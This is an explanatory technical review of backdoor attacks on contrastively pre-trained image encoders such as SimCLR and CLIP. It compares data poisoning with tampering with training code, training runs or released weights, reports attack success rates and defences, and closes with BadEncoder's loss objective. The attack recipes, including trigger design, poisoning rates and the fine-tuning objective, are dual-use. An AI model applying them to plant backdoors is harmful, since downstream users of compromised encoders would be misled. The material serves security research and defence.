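# Backdoors planted through the contrastive pre-training process, and how they differ from data poisoning

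## Contrastive pre-training and the places an attacker can interfere

Contrastive pre-training teaches a neural network to describe images without human labels. The network, called an encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training adjusts the encoder until two views of the same item get similar feature vectors and different items get dissimilar ones. Laboratories with large computing budgets pre-train encoders on huge image collections and publish them, and other people build classifiers on top of them, often with few labelled examples of their own.

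Anyone who builds on a published encoder inherits any backdoor hidden in it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger, which may be a visible patch in the corner of a photograph or a change too faint to notice. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder through data poisoning or process compromise. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add or alter training examples, and the victim trains with untampered code. Process compromise, as used here, covers attacks that leave the stored dataset unchanged and alter the training code, the training run or the resulting weights.

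### Pre-training with SimCLR

The usual textbook example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). SimCLR trains on batches of N unlabelled images. An augmentation routine makes two random variants of each image, called views, by cropping it, blurring it and so on, which gives 2N views per batch. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small second network, the projection head, maps that vector to another vector, z. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair.

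The training images have no labels. The only supervision is which views belong together, and this comes from the augmentation code that made them. Anyone who can edit that code can therefore change which views count as the same item without changing any stored images.

For a positive pair (i, j), the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

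Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The sum in the denominator runs over every other view in the batch, including the true partner. The fraction is the true partner's share of that sum, and the loss approaches zero as the share approaches one.

For example, a batch of two images yields four views, so each view has one partner from the same image and two strangers from the other. Suppose the similarity to the partner is 0.9, the similarity to each stranger is 0.1, and the temperature is 0.5. The partner contributes exp(1.8), about 6.05, and each stranger contributes exp(0.2), about 1.22. The partner's share is 6.05 / (6.05 + 2.44), or 0.71, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of that share, about 0.34. If the encoder could not tell the views apart, the partner's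 share would be one third and the loss about 1.10. The temperature sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give a loss below 0.001, leaving almost nothing for training to correct.

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the projection head together to lower the sum of these losses over all positive pairs. Chen and colleagues found that placing the head, a learnable nonlinear step, between the feature vector and the loss substantially improved the features. After training, they discarded the head and evaluated the encoder by freezing its weights and training a simple linear classifier on the feature vectors.

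Related methods also use two views of each image but differ in whether and how they use negatives. Dai, Gao and colleagues describe the main ones in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026), where they run data-poisoning attacks against four such methods. MoCo v2 draws its negatives from a running queue of earlier images instead of the current batch. BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives. They only pull the two views of an image together, and an asymmetry between the two branches of the network prevents the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

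### Pre-training with captions

CLIP, the OpenAI system that Radford and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), replaces the two augmented views with an image and its caption. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. A batch of N image-caption pairs contains N real pairings and N² − N wrong ones. Training raises the similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the wrong ones, with a symmetric loss that scores each image against all the captions in the batch and each caption against all the images. The training set held 400 million pairs collected from the internet. The shared space also lets CLIP classify images without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign.", and the text encoder turns each sentence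 into a vector. The image encoder does the same for a new image, and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence has the most similar vector. CLIP reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs.

### How a classifier inherits a backdoor

A downstream classifier is a classifier built on a pre-trained encoder's feature vectors for a particular task. That task can be very different from the pre-training data. In *BadEncoder* (2021), a paper on implanting a backdoor in a finished encoder, Jia, Liu and Gong used SimCLR to pre-train an encoder on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, which are small pictures of animals and vehicles, with the labels removed. They then passed 39,200 labelled photographs of traffic signs, in 43 categories, through the encoder and trained a small network on the resulting vectors. With an untampered encoder, this classifier identified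 81.84% of the test signs correctly, although CIFAR10 has no class for traffic signs.

The classifier receives only the feature vector. If an encoder gives a triggered picture nearly the same vector as a stop sign, the classifier will label it a stop sign whatever the picture shows, even if the classifier was built with clean labels and untampered code. Jia and colleagues point out that earlier backdoor attacks on classifiers had to corrupt the classifier's own training, by poisoning its labelled data, fine-tuning it or tampering with its training algorithm. Such attacks fail when that training is sound, and they can't be used on a zero-shot classifier, which has no training step. An attack on the encoder works in both cases.

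A backdoor differs from an adversarial perturbation, which is a pattern that makes an unmodified model misclassify. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that a backdoor attacker has to change both the model and its input when the model is in use. They therefore regard a backdoor as a weaker version of a universal perturbation, which works on any input. After the backdoor is planted, someone still has to put the trigger in front of the camera or into the file.

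Researchers evaluate these attacks by their attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the downstream classifier assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate and wants clean accuracy to be the same as it would be with an untampered encoder, since a classifier that performs badly on ordinary images could prompt someone to inspect it.

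Some triggered images are classified as the target class even without a backdoor, so an attack success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Jia and colleagues measured this baseline using classifiers built on a clean encoder. With the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, it was 2.79% for traffic signs and 10.38% for STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. About a tenth of the STL10 test images belong to the target class, so a classifier that ignored the trigger would be expected to put roughly a tenth of the triggered images there. For SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the baseline was 37.53%, which Jia and colleagues attribute to class imbalance, since their target, the digit one, is the most common class. A success rate of 40% would therefore indicate a strong effect on the traffic signs but almost none on the house numbers.

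The name of the second measure also varies. Jia and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the classifier built on the clean encoder, and call the same measurement "backdoored accuracy" when the classifier is built on the backdoored encoder. Under the definition above, both count as clean accuracy, and the difference between them is the damage an attack does to ordinary performance.

### Four attackers along the pipeline

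Many people handle an encoder before it reaches a user. Somebody collects the images, usually by crawling the web. Engineers assemble the training code, much of it from public libraries. An operator runs the training, which produces a file of weights, and a laboratory publishes that file. Other people download it, adapt it and post their own copies. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao et al., 2020) lists six attack surfaces in machine-learning pipelines generally: data collection, code poisoning, outsourced training, pre-trained models, collaborative learning and changes after deployment. The first four correspond closely to the places where an attacker can interfere with an encoder before its user receives it.

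| Attacker | Can change | Can see | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some training images or captions | Their own examples and any public part of the dataset | Data poisoning |
| Code contributor | The training code | The source code | Process compromise: code-only attack |
| Operator of the training run | Data, code, settings and weights | Everything up to publication | Process compromise |
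| Republisher | The finished weights | The finished encoder and images of their own | Process compromise: weight modification |

The data contributor has the least power over training. Dai and colleagues stress that someone who posts images where a crawler will find them cannot intervene in the run or modify the loss. Image-only training also has no labels to falsify. Image-text training has captions, but Dai and colleagues leave poisoned image-text pairs out of their evaluation because altering a caption resembles altering a label, which they consider the easier attack. Papers differ in how much they assume the data contributor knows. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting backdoored inputs, assumes an attacker who knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning, the wider family to which contrastive training belongs. Some published poisoning attacks require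 considerably more knowledge. Dai and colleagues list knowledge of the downstream task among the restrictive assumptions they found, and a person who uploads pictures to the web will often lack it. The data contributor also cannot check the outcome until the encoder is available to query. They can rehearse on a private copy of the training procedure, but the victim's settings may differ.

An attacker can also interfere by contributing code. Machine-learning projects take in code from open-source and proprietary repositories through automated build tools, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that code-management platforms are an established route for malicious code. According to Gao and colleagues, an attacker who only contributes code cannot see the training data, the execution of the code, the resulting model, or even the model's accuracy. But the code runs on the victim's machine with the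 victim's data in memory. It can create triggered images while the loss is being computed and discard them afterwards, so inspecting the stored dataset would not reveal them. Gao and colleagues think this kind of attack has the widest set of potential victims, because one altered low-level library reaches every project that uses it.

The operator of the training run, who may be the laboratory itself, one of its employees or an outside contractor, has information that a code contributor lacks. The operator picks the data, the architecture and the settings, monitors the loss, and can build a test classifier to measure the attack success rate before release. If the backdoor is weak, the operator can adjust something and try again. This feedback is useful because planting a backdoor means training one network on two objectives at once, the ordinary one and the hidden one, and each must be given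 a weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that the right balance depends on the data and the model, so a code-only attacker cannot compute it in advance, while an operator can tune it.

A republisher attacks after training is over. Jia and colleagues describe a third party who takes a clean encoder from its provider, fine-tunes it to add a backdoor and offers the altered version for download, for instance on GitHub. This attacker has no influence on the original training run and may never have seen the pre-training data. The attack requires the encoder's weights, a shadow dataset (unlabelled images used for the fine-tuning) and at least one reference image, which is a picture of the target class. The fine-tuning trains the encoder to give triggered inputs feature vectors similar to the reference image's. Jia and colleagues collected their reference images from the internet. Like the operator,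 the republisher can test the backdoored encoder before posting it. The attack's weak point is distribution, because the user has to download the altered copy instead of the original. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their attack matters only to people who take encoders from an untrusted source.

They also consider an untrusted provider who pre-trains an encoder, as the operator does, but adds the backdoor afterwards with the republisher's technique and then releases the encoder. For this attack, the provider's only advantage over the republisher is being able to use the pre-training data as the shadow dataset. Neither attacker can access the labelled data used to train the downstream classifier or influence how its builder trains it.

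### Competing names for the same attackers

"Data poisoning" has a fairly stable meaning in this literature, but the names for other attacks vary. Han, Sun and colleagues, in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024), write "model poisoning"; Chen, Gui and colleagues write "training manipulation"; and Dai and colleagues write "encoder-controlled poisoning". Each term corresponds roughly to process compromise, but none separates tampering while the encoder trains from altering a finished encoder, a distinction worth keeping.

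Han and colleagues describe model poisoning in two ways. They first apply the term to encoders that users obtain from third-party platforms with unknown training histories, which would suit a republisher. Later in the paper they apply it to interference with the training process by attackers who have access to the training schedule, which suits an operator. Dai and colleagues sort attacks by whether they depend on controlling the encoder's training, but their examples of such control include "model parameters" alongside loss functions and optimisation strategies. Their category therefore includes BadEncoder and GhostEncoder, which both fine-tune an existing encoder. *DEFUSE* first presents direct manipulation of the encoder's parameters as the alternative to poisoning the dataset, but in its threat model the alternative is full control over pre-training, including the data, the architecture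 and the training pipeline. A code contributor fits neither scenario in that threat model, having more power than a data poisoner but far less than full control.

The word "poisoning" is also ambiguous. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attack "code poisoning" although the stored dataset stays clean. Gao and colleagues use "model poisoning" in an established sense from collaborative learning, where many participants train one model together and a malicious participant submits corrupted updates. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) defines backdoor attacks as introducing "poisoned data or model updates" and divides them by stage into centralised and collaborative training. This scheme has no category for attacks that alter the training code or modify a finished encoder.

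*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Slides by Vassilev list the attacker's possible capabilities as control over the training set, control over the model, control over source code, and query access. This list is closer to the four positions above because it includes source code separately, but "model control" could still describe either an operator or a republisher.

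The merged names overstate the access that some attacks need. Chen, Gui and colleagues classify BadEncoder as requiring full control of pre-training, but an outsider could carry it out with a downloaded copy of the weights and some unlabelled images. A company that relied on that label might decide it was safe because it trusted the laboratory that trained its encoder, and never check whether the file on its servers was the one the laboratory had released.

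## Poisoned images in the pre-training dataset

Data poisoning is the baseline for evaluating process compromise. If access to code or weights makes a difference, an attacker with that access should be able to do something that a data contributor can't do, or can't do reliably.

### How a trigger becomes attached to a class without labels

Someone poisoning a labelled dataset can paste a patch onto pictures of cats and label them as dogs. This doesn't work on unlabelled images, so the attack that Saha, Tejankar and colleagues describe in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* uses random cropping instead. The attacker picks a target class, for example Rottweilers, and pastes a small coloured patch at a random place on photographs of Rottweilers. The training code later cuts two random crops from each photograph. Sometimes one crop contains the patch and the other contains the dog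 without it. The two crops form a positive pair, so training pulls their feature vectors together.

The same thing happens with hundreds of other poisoned photographs. Because their backgrounds vary but the breed and the patch recur, the encoder learns to give the patch features similar to those of the dogs. If someone then pastes the patch onto a picture of a laptop, the picture's feature vector moves towards those of the Rottweilers, and a downstream classifier is likely to label it a Rottweiler.

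Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100, a random set of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 training images each. They poisoned every training image of the target class, about 1% of the dataset, and pre-trained with MoCo v2. They then trained a linear classifier on clean labelled images and pasted the patch onto the validation images. With Rottweilers as the target, the classifier built on a clean encoder wrongly labelled 14 patched images as Rottweilers, while the one built on the backdoored encoder wrongly labelled 3,441. Over five target classes, the backdoored encoder produced an average of 2,383 false positives, ranging from 409 for ambulances to 4,024 for laptops. With 50 validation images per class, about 4,950 images could have been false positives, so the average corresponds to an attack success rate of roughly 48%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 67.8% against 68.0%.

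Two further experiments support the cropping explanation. Saha and colleagues trained encoders on the same poisoned images with Jigsaw and RotNet, older methods that learn by reordering the pieces of an image and by predicting its rotation. Neither method pulls two views of an image together, and neither produced more than 103 false positives for any target. In the second experiment, they pasted the patch onto a random 5% of training images across all classes. With a classifier trained on 1% of the labels, accuracy on patched images fell by about 8 points, from 49.4% to 41.7%. The targeted attack had cut it by about 16 points under the same conditions, with about a fifth as many poisoned images. The random placement had a smaller effect because a patch that appears with every kind of object doesn't become strongly associated with any of them.

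### Composing an image around the crop

Saha's attack, which later papers call SSL-Backdoor, does not reliably teach the encoder to use the patch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* that both crops of a poisoned image come from a picture of a Rottweiler, so the encoder can often match them without using the patch. The attack also needs hundreds of images of the target class.

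Their alternative, CorruptEncoder, builds each poisoned image from separate parts. The attacker cuts an object out of a reference image and places it in an unrelated background, with the trigger some distance away. Using different backgrounds prevents the trigger from becoming associated with the scenery of one photograph. Zhang and colleagues chose the sizes and positions to maximise the probability that one crop shows only the object and the other only the trigger:

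$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here s is the side length of a square crop and S is its largest possible value. p₁(s) is the probability that the first crop falls inside the object and misses the trigger, and p₂(s) is the probability that the second crop contains the whole trigger and misses the object. The calculation relies only on the victim using random crops, and requires no knowledge of the victim's encoder or loss function.

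Zhang and colleagues pre-trained an encoder with MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, which they call ImageNet100-A. They used three reference images and poisoned 0.5% of the dataset, then attacked a chosen class in each of four downstream tasks. The attack success rate was 96.2% when the downstream task used the same 100 classes, 89.9% for 100 other ImageNet classes, 89% for flowers and 72.1% for pets. In the same comparison, SSL-Backdoor reached 5.5% on ImageNet100-A, compared with 0.4% for a clean encoder.

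### Triggers that survive augmentation

A second kind of attack works with almost any crop of the image. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) presented CTRL, which adds a faint repeating pattern to the colour channels of target-class images. The pattern covers the whole image, so nearly every crop contains both the pattern and part of the object.

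Li and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model. Let x be a target-class image, r the trigger and x\* the poisoned image, and suppose the encoder f approximately mixes their features:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the mixture. Write u and v for the features of the object and the trigger in one view of the poisoned image, and u′ and v′ for their features in the other view. The similarity between the two views is then

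$$(1-\alpha)^2\, u\cdot u' \;+\; \alpha^2\, v\cdot v' \;+\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\left[u\cdot v' + v\cdot u'\right]$$

The first term compares the object with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the bracket compares the object with the trigger. Training raises the whole sum, and can do so by giving the object and the trigger similar features. The weight on the bracket, α(1−α), is 0.25 when α is one half but only 0.09 when α is 0.1 or 0.9, so a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak.

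With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, all from one target class, CTRL's success rate was 85.3% with SimCLR, 74.9% with SimSiam and 61.9% with BYOL. The abstract reports a success rate of at least 99% with at most 1% of the data poisoned, but reaching it requires a stronger trigger at test time. With SimCLR, success rose from 36% when the test-time trigger was as strong as the one in the poisoned images to 99% when Li and colleagues made it five times as strong. On ImageNet-100, with the images shrunk to 64 pixels square, the default attack's success rate was between 20.4% and 39.2%.

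Augmentation is only one of the obstacles. Contrastive training also spreads different images apart, and two poisoned images in the same batch count as different images. The pressure that keeps Rottweilers from collapsing into a single point therefore also separates poisoned images from one another, which can loosen the link between trigger and class. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, argue that fixed triggers fail largely because they ignore this pressure. Their method, BLTO, rehearses the victim's training and adjusts the trigger to suit:

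$$\max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}\left[S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}(x;\theta)$$

The constraint on the right trains a stand-in encoder f on a poisoned dataset D_b with the ordinary contrastive loss. The objective on the left adjusts a trigger generator g so that any image x carrying the trigger gets features similar to those of a reference image x_r, after random augmentations t₁ and t₂. The procedure alternates between the two steps, so the trigger adapts as the encoder learns.

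Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of each dataset. The attack's success rate was 84.6% to 94.8% for trucks in CIFAR-10 and 96.5% to 99.8% for the nautilus class in ImageNet-100. The stand-in model used SimSiam, but the trigger worked at least as well on CIFAR-10 when the victim used SimCLR or BYOL. It also worked when most of the victim's data came from a source the attacker had not used to prepare the attack.

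### When the attacker also writes the captions

Image-text training makes the attacker's job much easier. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put a small checkerboard patch on varied photographs and paired them with captions mentioning the target class. The caption acts as a label, so the attack doesn't depend on two crops of an image containing different things.

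Training can bring the features of a patched image and its caption together by changing either the image encoder or the text encoder, but the attacker wants the image encoder to change. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because moving the features of one recurring patch is easier than moving the features of every caption.

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 (0.01%) of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, a dataset of captioned web images. The resulting CLIP-style models assigned patched images to the target ImageNet class about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. The average similarity between two unrelated images rose from about 0.1 to 0.78 when both had the patch. A linear classifier built on the same encoder was sometimes unaffected when the zero-shot classifier was vulnerable, and Carlini and Terzis do not explain why.

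The number of poisoned pairs seemed to matter more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the effect on image similarity was about the same in a dataset of 50,000 pairs as in one of 3 million. With 75, the effect held in datasets of up to a million pairs but weakened in larger ones.

| Attack | Pre-training data | Share poisoned | Target | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (Saha and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | About 1% | Five classes in turn | About 48% on average with MoCo v2, converted from false positives |
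| Carlini and Terzis | Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | 0.01% | An ImageNet class | About 50%, zero-shot |
| CTRL (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 1% | One CIFAR-10 class | 61.9% to 85.3%; 99% with a stronger test-time trigger |
| CorruptEncoder (Zhang and colleagues) | ImageNet100-A | 0.5% | One class in each of four downstream tasks | 72.1% to 96.2% |
| BLTO (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10; ImageNet-100 | 1% | Truck; nautilus | 84.6% to 94.8%; 96.5% to 99.8% |

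The same poisoning rate can mean very different attacks on different datasets. One per cent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, a tenth of the target class, while one per cent of ImageNet-100 is about as many images as the whole target class contains. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning an entire class isn't feasible in practice, and when they poisoned half of it, the average number of false positives fell from 2,383 to 571. The rates used in image-only attacks are even harder to reach on larger datasets. Carlini and Terzis estimate that an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's dataset to match the rates of earlier attacks, which they call unrealistic.

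### What the data contributor cannot set

The victim's choice of augmentations can defeat an attack by accident. Sun and colleagues ran CTRL on ImageNet-100 with and without Gaussian blur among the augmentations. CTRL succeeded 35.6% of the time without blur and 1.0% with it, which is the chance rate for 100 classes. BLTO's success rate stayed near 99% in both cases.

An improved version of CorruptEncoder shows how a contributor can work around having no access to the loss. Zhang and colleagues noticed that linking the trigger to the reference object can pull the object's features away from the rest of its class, so that a downstream classifier mislabels the object and the attack fails. They wanted training to bring the trigger close to the object while keeping the object close to its class. Someone with access to the code could write both goals into the loss and weight them. Zhang and colleagues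 instead had to add a second kind of poisoned image, which joins two pictures of the target class, and balance the two goals by adjusting the proportion of each kind.

The data contributor also has to guess what people will build on the encoder. SSL-Backdoor, CTRL and BLTO attach the trigger to a class in the pre-training data, which a downstream task may not include. Li and colleagues tested this with CTRL by pre-training on CIFAR-100 and building a classifier for CIFAR-10. The backdoor still reduced accuracy from 55.7% on clean images to 20.5% on triggered ones, but the attacker no longer chose the predicted class. Triggered images tended to be classified as whichever available classes resembled the original target. CorruptEncoder instead uses reference objects from a downstream class the attacker has chosen in advance, which gives control over the outcome but requires knowing the task.

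Even when the attacker has the right class, the downstream developer can weaken the attack by fine-tuning the encoder. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model instead of training only the classifier, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 71.7%.

### How reliably the attacks reproduce

Dai and colleagues re-ran six image-only attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with "truck" as the target class and trained with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. With ten classes, a classifier guessing at random would choose "truck" about 10% of the time.

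BLTO and Noisy Alignment, a 2025 attack that also composes images around the crop, both reproduced well. BLTO's success rates were between 90.8% and 92.8% across the four methods, and Noisy Alignment's were all over 88%. SSL-Backdoor ranged from about 13% to 39%. CTRL reached 97.9% with SimCLR and 93.2% with SimSiam, but only about 66% with BYOL and chance level with MoCo v2. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that splices two images together, stayed at chance with all four methods, though PoisonedEncoder is designed to target particular chosen inputs, not any image carrying a trigger.

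Dai and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-100 with the four attacks that had shown some effect. SSL-Backdoor and CTRL fell to near chance. BLTO lost about ten percentage points, and Noisy Alignment stayed close to 100% with three methods and around 85% with MoCo v2. Two of the six attacks therefore worked across both datasets and all four training methods.

CorruptEncoder's failure is hard to reconcile with its published results. Dai and colleagues attribute it to the presence of the target class in the pre-training data, where thousands of clean truck images interfere with the link between trigger and class. But Zhang and colleagues had their best result, 96.2%, on ImageNet100-A, which they used for both pre-training and the downstream task, so the target class was present there too. The explanation may still hold in a weaker form, since trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, while a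 class in ImageNet100-A makes up about a hundredth. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 pixels across, which leaves little room for an object and a trigger in separate crops. Testing CorruptEncoder on ImageNet-100 might have resolved the question, but Dai and colleagues dropped it before that test.

CTRL's reported attack success rates vary just as widely. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and SimCLR as the training method, Li and colleagues report 85.3%, Sun and colleagues 32.2% and Dai and colleagues 97.9%. The papers use different training recipes, and the blur experiment shows that changing a single augmentation can have a large effect.

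### Why defences from supervised learning struggle

Many backdoor defences assume that poisoned examples are represented differently from clean ones somewhere inside the network. This is often true in supervised learning, because the label constrains only the output. A classifier can learn to label patched images "dog" without representing them like images of dogs. Contrastive training has no labels, and a backdoor there works by bringing triggered images and target-class images together in the feature space, which Li and colleagues call entanglement.

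Entanglement in CTRL was measured by finding the 100 clean images nearest to each of 1,000 triggered images in the feature space. As the trigger got stronger, the share of these neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100%, then dropped back to 0 when the trigger began to dominate the features. The attack success rate rose and fell in the same way, with a lag. In a supervised attack, by contrast, the success rate climbed to around 100% and stayed there, so it didn't depend on entanglement.

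CTRL was much harder to detect than the supervised attacks. SCAn, a defence that looks for statistical anomalies in the feature vectors of each class, caught 97% of triggered images in a supervised attack with a patch, 63% in a supervised attack with CTRL's own trigger, and 28% against CTRL itself, with false alarms held at 0.5%. The fainter trigger accounts for part of the decline from 97%, but the drop from 63% to 28% accompanies the change from supervised to contrastive training. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of poisoned examples within a class, failed to identify the target class even when Li and colleagues supplied it with labels that a contrastive dataset wouldn't have.

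*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, compared how quickly models learn poisoned images in supervised and contrastive training. In supervised attacks with a fixed patch or a frequency pattern, the loss on poisoned images dropped to almost zero within a few epochs, because a trigger is easier to learn than a real object. A defender can therefore look for images the model learns suspiciously fast. In contrastive training with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, the loss on poisoned images fell at about the same pace as on clean ones. Recognising the trigger isn't enough to bring the loss down, since the encoder still has to tell each poisoned image from the others with the same trigger. Li and colleagues conclude that defences which separate poisoned data by learning speed or feature distribution tend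 to fail against contrastive attacks, and that defences applied to the finished downstream classifier are often ineffective too.

### Filtering the data and changing the training

Inspecting the images by hand is largely impractical. Saha and colleagues note that it would cost about as much as labelling the dataset, and avoiding that cost is the reason for using unlabelled data. Carlini and Terzis add that the automatic cleaning of web datasets, such as removing duplicates, is meant to reduce noise and not as a security measure.

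Another defense, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is localized cropping, which takes the two crops from nearby regions of an image. Both crops then tend to contain the object, or both the trigger, so training is less likely to connect the two. This lowered attack success rates but also made the encoder less useful, because contrastive features owe much of their quality to learning to match distant parts of an image. Methods that don't align views at all lose even more usefulness. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, two such methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, resisted the backdoor but reached only 46% and 48% clean accuracy, against 68% for MoCo v2 and 78% for BYOL. It is also not obvious how localized cropping could stop CTRL, whose trigger is present in both crops wherever they are taken.

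A defender with some trusted images can instead use them to train a fresh encoder to imitate the suspect one, a technique called distillation. Because these images don't contain the trigger, the new encoder has little chance to learn it. Using clean images equal to a quarter of ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues cut the average number of false positives from 2,383 to about 20, while clean accuracy fell from 68% to 62%. Distillation was much less effective against BLTO, reducing the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 90.3% to 81.1%.

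Filtering needs some property that poisoned images share, and entanglement doesn't remove every such property. Dai and colleagues found that triggered images crowd together in the feature space whatever they originally showed, even when the attack success rate is low. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, use this crowding to find poisoned images while training is still under way. Their defence works as follows:

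1. It computes the feature vectors of the training images during training and picks out those whose nearest neighbours are unusually close.
2. It compares these candidates with ten known clean images from each class. An ordinary image should lie near at least one class, so the defence keeps only candidates that lie far from all of them.
3. It repeats the search in later epochs and retains the images it flags each time, until the set stops changing. It then adds other images with similar features, to catch poisoned ones the strict search missed.
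4. It fine-tunes the encoder to push the flagged images' features apart, removes those images from the dataset and continues training on the rest.

Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT against CTRL with 1% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.0% to 2.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.0%. Without its fine-tuning step, DIFT left the success rate at 86.4%. A simpler defence, which filters with a general-purpose clustering algorithm and retrains from scratch, left it at 47.4%, plausibly because the filter missed some poisoned images. Li and colleagues had found that CTRL still succeeded almost half the time at half the poisoning rate. Adding a step to the simpler defence that prunes suspicious parts of the network lowered the success rate to 13.1%. On ImageNet-100, DIFT reduced the success rate from 49.1% to 5.3%, but accuracy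 fell further than on CIFAR-10, from 50.2% to 45.9%.

DIFT's second step relies on poisoned images lying far from every class, which is hard to reconcile with entanglement, where they mix with the target class. Trigger strength may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used a trigger twice as strong as the one in Li and colleagues' poisoned images, and Li's measurements show that entanglement fades as the trigger gets stronger, while the attack keeps working up to a point. Zhu and colleagues also tested SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder, but not BLTO, the strongest of the attacks described here.

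The defence assumes that someone can name the classes in the dataset and supply clean examples of each, which is easy for CIFAR-10 and much harder for a crawl of the web. It also relies on finding poisoned images in the pre-training data, and an attacker who fine-tunes a finished encoder puts none there. Zhu and colleagues leave backdoors implanted after training to future work.

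## BadEncoder: implanting a backdoor in a finished encoder

BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues released in 2021 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, fine-tunes a clean pre-trained encoder until any image carrying the trigger gets almost the same feature vector as a picture of the target class. Because the attacker modifies the encoder after pre-training, they don't have to get poisoned images past the victim's filters and augmentations. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting triggered images, counts BadEncoder among the pioneering attacks on image encoders.

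### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the encoder's weights, a shadow dataset and a reference image. The attacker must also choose a downstream task and a target class in advance, because the reference image must show that class. The reference image is the only image whose class the attacker has to know.

An older method, the Latent Backdoor Attack, needs much more labelled data than BadEncoder. It plants the backdoor in a "teacher" classifier from which other people derive their own, and requires labelled examples of the target class and of the other classes. Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders, using the same reference image as BadEncoder plus half of the STL10 test images from the other classes. On the remaining test images, its attack success rate was 12.77%, compared with 99.59% for BadEncoder. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to BadEncoder optimising the encoder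 directly, while the older method works through a classifier built on top of the encoder.

### The objective

Let f be the clean encoder and f′ the copy that the attacker alters. Let x_r be the reference image, D the shadow dataset, and x ⊕ e a shadow image x with the trigger e pasted onto it. With one target class and one reference image, the attack has three loss terms:

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_r)\big)$$

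$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(x_r),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here s is cosine similarity. Because of the minus signs, greater similarity means a lower loss, and each term has a minimum of −1.

L₀ makes triggered images imitate the reference image. L₁ keeps the reference image's features close to what they were in the clean encoder, so that a downstream classifier will still recognise it as the target class. L₂ does the same for clean shadow images, which preserves clean accuracy. The attacker minimises the weighted sum

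$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The altered encoder f′ begins as an exact copy of f, and gradient descent then changes it in small steps on batches of shadow images, while f stays fixed for comparison.

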